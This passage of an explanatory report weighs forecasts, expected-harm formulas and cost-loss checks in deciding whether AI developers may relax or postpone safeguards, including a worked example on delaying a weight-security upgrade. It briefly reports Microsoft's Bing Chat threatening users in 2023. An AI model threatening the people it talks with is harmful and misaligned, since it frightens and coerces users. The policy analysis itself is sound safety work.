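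Each forecast has to be precise enough to bet on. In one of Abaluck's examples, the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The incident counts only if access to GPT-7 contributed substantially.

Such disasters are too rare to show whether the forecasts are accurate, so Abaluck would first test the forecasting models on more common events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. On public questions, the best models now roughly match the median forecast from members of the public and are still worse than superforecasters. A model that predicts release dates well might still be poor at predicting epidemics. Abaluck does not set a trigger level, but says that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a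 year would require immediate action.

A reviewer deciding whether to relax a safeguard needs two forecasts, one with the safeguard and one without it. Abaluck warns that such comparisons depend heavily on the details of the measure. They can also mislead. If developers usually drop safeguards only from models they know to be harmless, a forecaster will correctly expect few disasters after one is dropped, but that doesn't make it safe to drop a safeguard from a dangerous model.

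Expected harm offers a way to decide how much risk is too much. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each kind of attack as

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the expected harm is $60 million, of which AI has added $40 million. The calculation then allows for how the developer releases the model. Limiting it to trusted users reduces the added harm, while publishing the weights can increase it.

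For an attack with several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If three stages succeed 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time. A model that helps only with the last stage, raising its success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, doubles the success rate of the whole attack. A model that helps only with the first stage would have to make it certain to succeed to have the same effect.

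Anterola and colleagues want every company to accept the same minimum standard, measured the same way, while remaining free to set stricter ones. The companies' thresholds now differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare them.

There is little evidence to put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for cyberattacks as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 1 per cent to that, the extra harm could be from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons. For automated research, which could worsen many dangers, they propose watching the pace of AI progress instead.

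### Whether to wait for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They don't say how to resolve it, because their review makes no policy recommendations.

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li leaned towards waiting before making large commitments. In the copy published by Stanford RegLab, they warned that passing significant legislation without clearly understanding the risks may do more harm than good. They asked for more research, more openness from developers, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions that might arise. *Transformer* observed that the blueprint closely resembled if-then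 commitments.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a government that waits for evidence may make that evidence harder to get. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report explaining the choices that had led to it.

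Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that the statement did not list. These are reasons to examine the argument closely, but they don't refute it, because people who ask for evidence in bad faith can still be right that it is missing.

Their most useful point is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as whether they may release a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce evidence.

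Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. They accept that paperwork is a burden, but think it is a much smaller one than a ban, and note that the largest developers had already promised the most demanding measures. But a small developer may find an outside risk assessment expensive.

The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly supports more reporting by frontier developers. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do with expensive, substantive safeguards while the evidence comes in.

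A reviewer should be especially reluctant to remove a safeguard that produces evidence, such as a log of everyone who copies a model's weights. Without the log, people might never find out that relaxing the other controls was a mistake.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has worried about acting too early. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) thought powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He had so far supported "no regret" actions that would be useful even if powerful AI took until 2040, such as building up independent testing and helping governments monitor the economy. He thought these actions would almost certainly not be enough if it came much sooner.

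But Clark expected people to regret stronger measures if the early date proved wrong. Extreme security would make life unpleasant for a developer's staff and slow their work, and the developer might eventually abandon the security measures. Compulsory testing before release could provoke a similar reaction. People who loudly predict a particular misuse that never happens will also find it harder to get others to listen next time. Some of these burdens would fall on Clark's company, so he isn't a neutral judge of them. His concern is still serious, because a safeguard introduced too early could be gone by the time it is needed.

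### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to postpone a security upgrade by nine months, which would save $20 million. A forecast gives a 97 per cent chance that none of the developer's models will cross a capability threshold during the delay. If one does, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will steal its weights, and the theft would cost $10 billion. Assume the upgrade would prevent the theft. All these figures are invented.

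The expected loss from postponing is

3% × 5% × $10,000 million = $15 million

The expected loss is less than the $20 million saved, so the proposal passes the cost-loss rule. It would fail if the chance of crossing the threshold were above 4 per cent, so the 3 per cent forecast leaves little room for error.

A reviewer should also ask what the $20 million saving consists of. If the developer will simply buy the same equipment nine months later, it saves only the interest, which at 8 per cent a year is $1.2 million, and the proposal would easily fail. If the $20 million is instead the cost of nine months of extra guards and slower work, the developer saves the full amount.

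The calculation also treats the theft of a model below the threshold as harmless. If such a theft cost a little over $100 million, it would wipe out the $5 million margin by which the proposal passes. This section sets that possibility aside too, so that the remaining checks deal only with the forecast.

The second check is the forecaster's record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that forecasts like this one fail less than 4 per cent of the time, the forecaster would need about 75 such forecasts in a row without a failure. Even a forecaster with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would have only about a one in ten chance of achieving this. Nobody has such a record for AI. AI reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

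So the reviewer has to allow for the chance that the forecasting method is broken. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, and that a model then has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. Using the formula for model error, the total chance of crossing is

90% × 3% + 10% × 50% = 2.7% + 5% = 7.7%

The expected loss rises to $38.5 million, and the proposal fails by $18.5 million.

The fourth check is whether the developer could still finish the upgrade in time after a warning. Suppose it tests its models every two months, needs a month to decide, and takes six months to install the upgrade. In the worst case, the upgrade is finished nine months after the first warning sign appears. If models normally take twelve months to get from that sign to the threshold, the developer has three months to spare.

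If the pace of progress doubles, the twelve months become six and the upgrade is three months late. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes this a realistic case to test. Deciding faster would not be enough, because installation alone takes all six months.

The proposal fails the fifth check as well, since it doesn't say what observation would end the postponement or who would look for it.

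### Which figure would reverse the verdict

The reviewer can now change one figure at a time and see when postponing the upgrade would break even.

| Figure | In the example | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from postponement | $20 million | $38.5 million |
| Cost of a theft | $10 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Chance of theft after a model crosses the threshold | 5% | 2.6% |
| Share of the theft risk that the upgrade removes | 100% | 52% |
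| Chance that the forecasting method is broken | 10% | 2.1% |
| Chance of crossing if the method is broken | 50% | 13% |
| Chance of crossing if the method is sound | 3% | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because the chance of a broken method accounts for $25 million of the expected loss by itself. The proposal would fail even if the forecast were 100 per cent instead of 97, so the developer has no reason to pay for a more confident forecast by the same method. It could pay for a second forecast by an independent method, which might bring the chance that both methods are broken below 2.1 per cent.

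The developer could also show that its weights are harder to steal than the reviewer assumed by hiring people to try. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of theft is below 2.6 per cent would take about 115 independent failed attempts, each as good as a real thief's.

The cost of a theft is harder to establish, but the reviewer only has to decide whether it is above or below $5.2 billion. According to Anterola and colleagues, California and New York count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A theft can exceed that money limit and still cost less than $5.2 billion. If it cost $2 billion, for example, the expected loss from postponing would be only $7.7 million, so on money alone the developer should postpone.

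### A staged version

The developer could also do only part of the upgrade. Suppose that $8 million would pay for tighter access controls, a log of every copy of the weights, and preparation for the rest of the upgrade, and that these measures would reduce the chance of theft from 5 to 1 per cent. The developer would postpone everything else and save $12 million.

| Choice | Spending | Expected loss from theft | Total |
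|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the upgrade on time | $20 million | 0 | $20 million |
| Postpone all of it | 0 | $38.5 million | $38.5 million |
| Do the first stage and postpone the rest | $8 million | $7.7 million | $15.7 million |

The staged plan is the cheapest, provided the first stage brings the chance of theft below about 1.6 per cent. The developer would need evidence for that too.

The preparatory work also shortens the restoration time. If it reduces installation from six months to two, the developer needs five months in total to notice a warning, decide and finish the upgrade. If progress doubles in speed, the developer has six months available, which leaves one month to spare.

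To pass the fifth check, the developer should settle the following before it postpones anything, much as the polio evaluation advised defining failure beforehand.

- It names a test result that will start the rest of the upgrade without further approval.
- Somebody who isn't responsible for the budget runs the test and reports the result.
- If a model is about to cross the threshold before the upgrade is ready, the developer stops training it until the work is finished.
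- The postponement ends on a fixed date unless the developer shows that the figures still support it.

The third condition could cost the developer far more than $20 million, because it might delay a product. But the developer's own forecast gives only a 3 per cent chance of having to pay. If the developer won't accept the condition, the reviewer should doubt that it believes the forecast.

### Do the invented figures decide the answer?

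Anyone who wants a particular answer can choose figures that produce it. A developer that put the chance of a broken method at 2 per cent would get approval, and an opponent who put the cost of a theft at $100 billion would make almost any postponement look reckless. Anterola and colleagues have the same problem with their much more detailed model of cyberattacks.

A manager who calls the risk "low enough" without doing the arithmetic is still making assumptions about theft and the damage it would do, but nobody else can check them. If the figures are written down, people who disagree can at least find out whether they differ on the forecast, the risk of theft or the damage.

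The reviewer can also look for a choice that does well over a wide range of figures. In the example, the staged plan is the cheapest of the three if a theft would cost between $2.6 billion and $15.6 billion. Postponing everything is cheapest below that range, and completing the upgrade on time is cheapest above it. If the experts' estimates run from $1 billion to $50 billion, any of the three could be the cheapest, and the reviewer should say that the calculation doesn't settle the choice.

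It helps to agree on the figures before calculating the result. Security staff or outside testers can estimate the chance of theft, and people with no stake in the forecast can estimate the chance that the forecast is faulty. Publishing the assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, lets others redo the calculation.

### What if rivals don't pay?

A developer that pays for security while its rivals do not may lose customers to them, and that loss belongs in the calculation as a cost of the upgrade. If the full upgrade would also lose the developer $18.5 million in business, postponing everything would break even.

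But the decision depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. When a customer moves to a rival, the developer loses a sale and the rival gains one, so the public loses much less than the developer. Theft, however, mostly harms people other than the developer. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion, its own expected loss from postponing is $3.85 million, and it would rather postpone, while a public authority that counted the whole loss would refuse. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, and it is a good reason not to leave the final decision to the developer.

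Requiring the same minimum security from every developer would remove most of the disadvantage, since rivals would have to pay for it too. The requirement would need an authority that can inspect and penalise developers, and Anterola and colleagues write as though none exists yet. Until one does, a careful developer may reasonably argue that holding back would only help a careless one, but it should have to estimate how likely that is and how much harm would follow. The argument is weaker for security than for most safeguards, because a rival may be the one who steals the weights.

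### Do safeguards only accumulate?

People will resist even a sensible safeguard if they expect never to get rid of it. *gpt2 five years on* excerpts an essay on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which Clark made this argument about governments. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, because governments are reluctant to give up powers once they have them. He concluded that it is better to support a few ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on one forecast. In the example, security that costs $20 million for nine months would cost about $27 million a year indefinitely if the developer could never relax it.

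However, governments and companies do sometimes relax or drop safeguards. Britain ran down its arms industry and later its stock of protective equipment, the EU postponed duties under its AI Act, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Clark was writing about powers legislators give a regulator, which may well last longer than a company's promise. His argument is therefore stronger against a new licensing agency than against a security upgrade that the developer controls.

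His later concern about a backlash could change the result in the example. Suppose an upgrade proves unnecessary this year and annoys the staff so much that the developer abandons it. If a model then crosses the threshold with its weights unprotected, the expected loss is 5 per cent of $10 billion, or $500 million. Avoiding a 4 per cent chance of that loss is worth $20 million, slightly more than the $18.5 million by which the proposal failed.

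A developer that makes this argument should support the 4 per cent estimate with evidence, such as how its staff have reacted to earlier security rules. The staged version may also avoid much of the backlash if it postpones the measures that staff dislike most.

Expiry dates partly address the ratchet. A legislature that is unsure about a new safeguard can adopt it for two years and renew it only if the risk is still above the break-even level. The researchers who signed the 2024 statement wanted strong evidence for highly committal policies, and a law that expires commits the government to less. Abaluck's proposal is similar because it lets the developer resume work when the forecast risk falls.

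Renewal should depend mainly on what the models can now do, how often people have tried to break in, and how the forecasts have turned out. Two years without a theft of the weights is less useful evidence, because the danger may have been small or the security may have worked.

An expiry date can also end a safeguard by neglect, if the reviewers are busy or find it convenient to miss the deadline. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what happens if there is no review. A safeguard that would take years to rebuild should continue, while a postponement should end, so that the developer has to present evidence to get more time.

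Suppose the developer in the example asked to postpone the whole upgrade for only three months. If the risk were spread evenly over the nine months, the shorter proposal would also fail, because the saving and the expected loss would both fall by two-thirds. But models are improving, so the early months may be safer. If only a tenth of the risk falls in the first three months, the expected loss is $3.85 million against a saving of about $6.7 million, and the shorter proposal passes.

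The other six months would save $13.3 million and carry an expected loss of $34.7 million, so on the same figures the reviewer should refuse to renew. The developer could change that decision only with new evidence, such as a second forecasting method or a long series of failed break-in attempts. It would have to gather that evidence during the first three months, because the upgrade takes six months to install and each month spent arguing about renewal is another month without protection.
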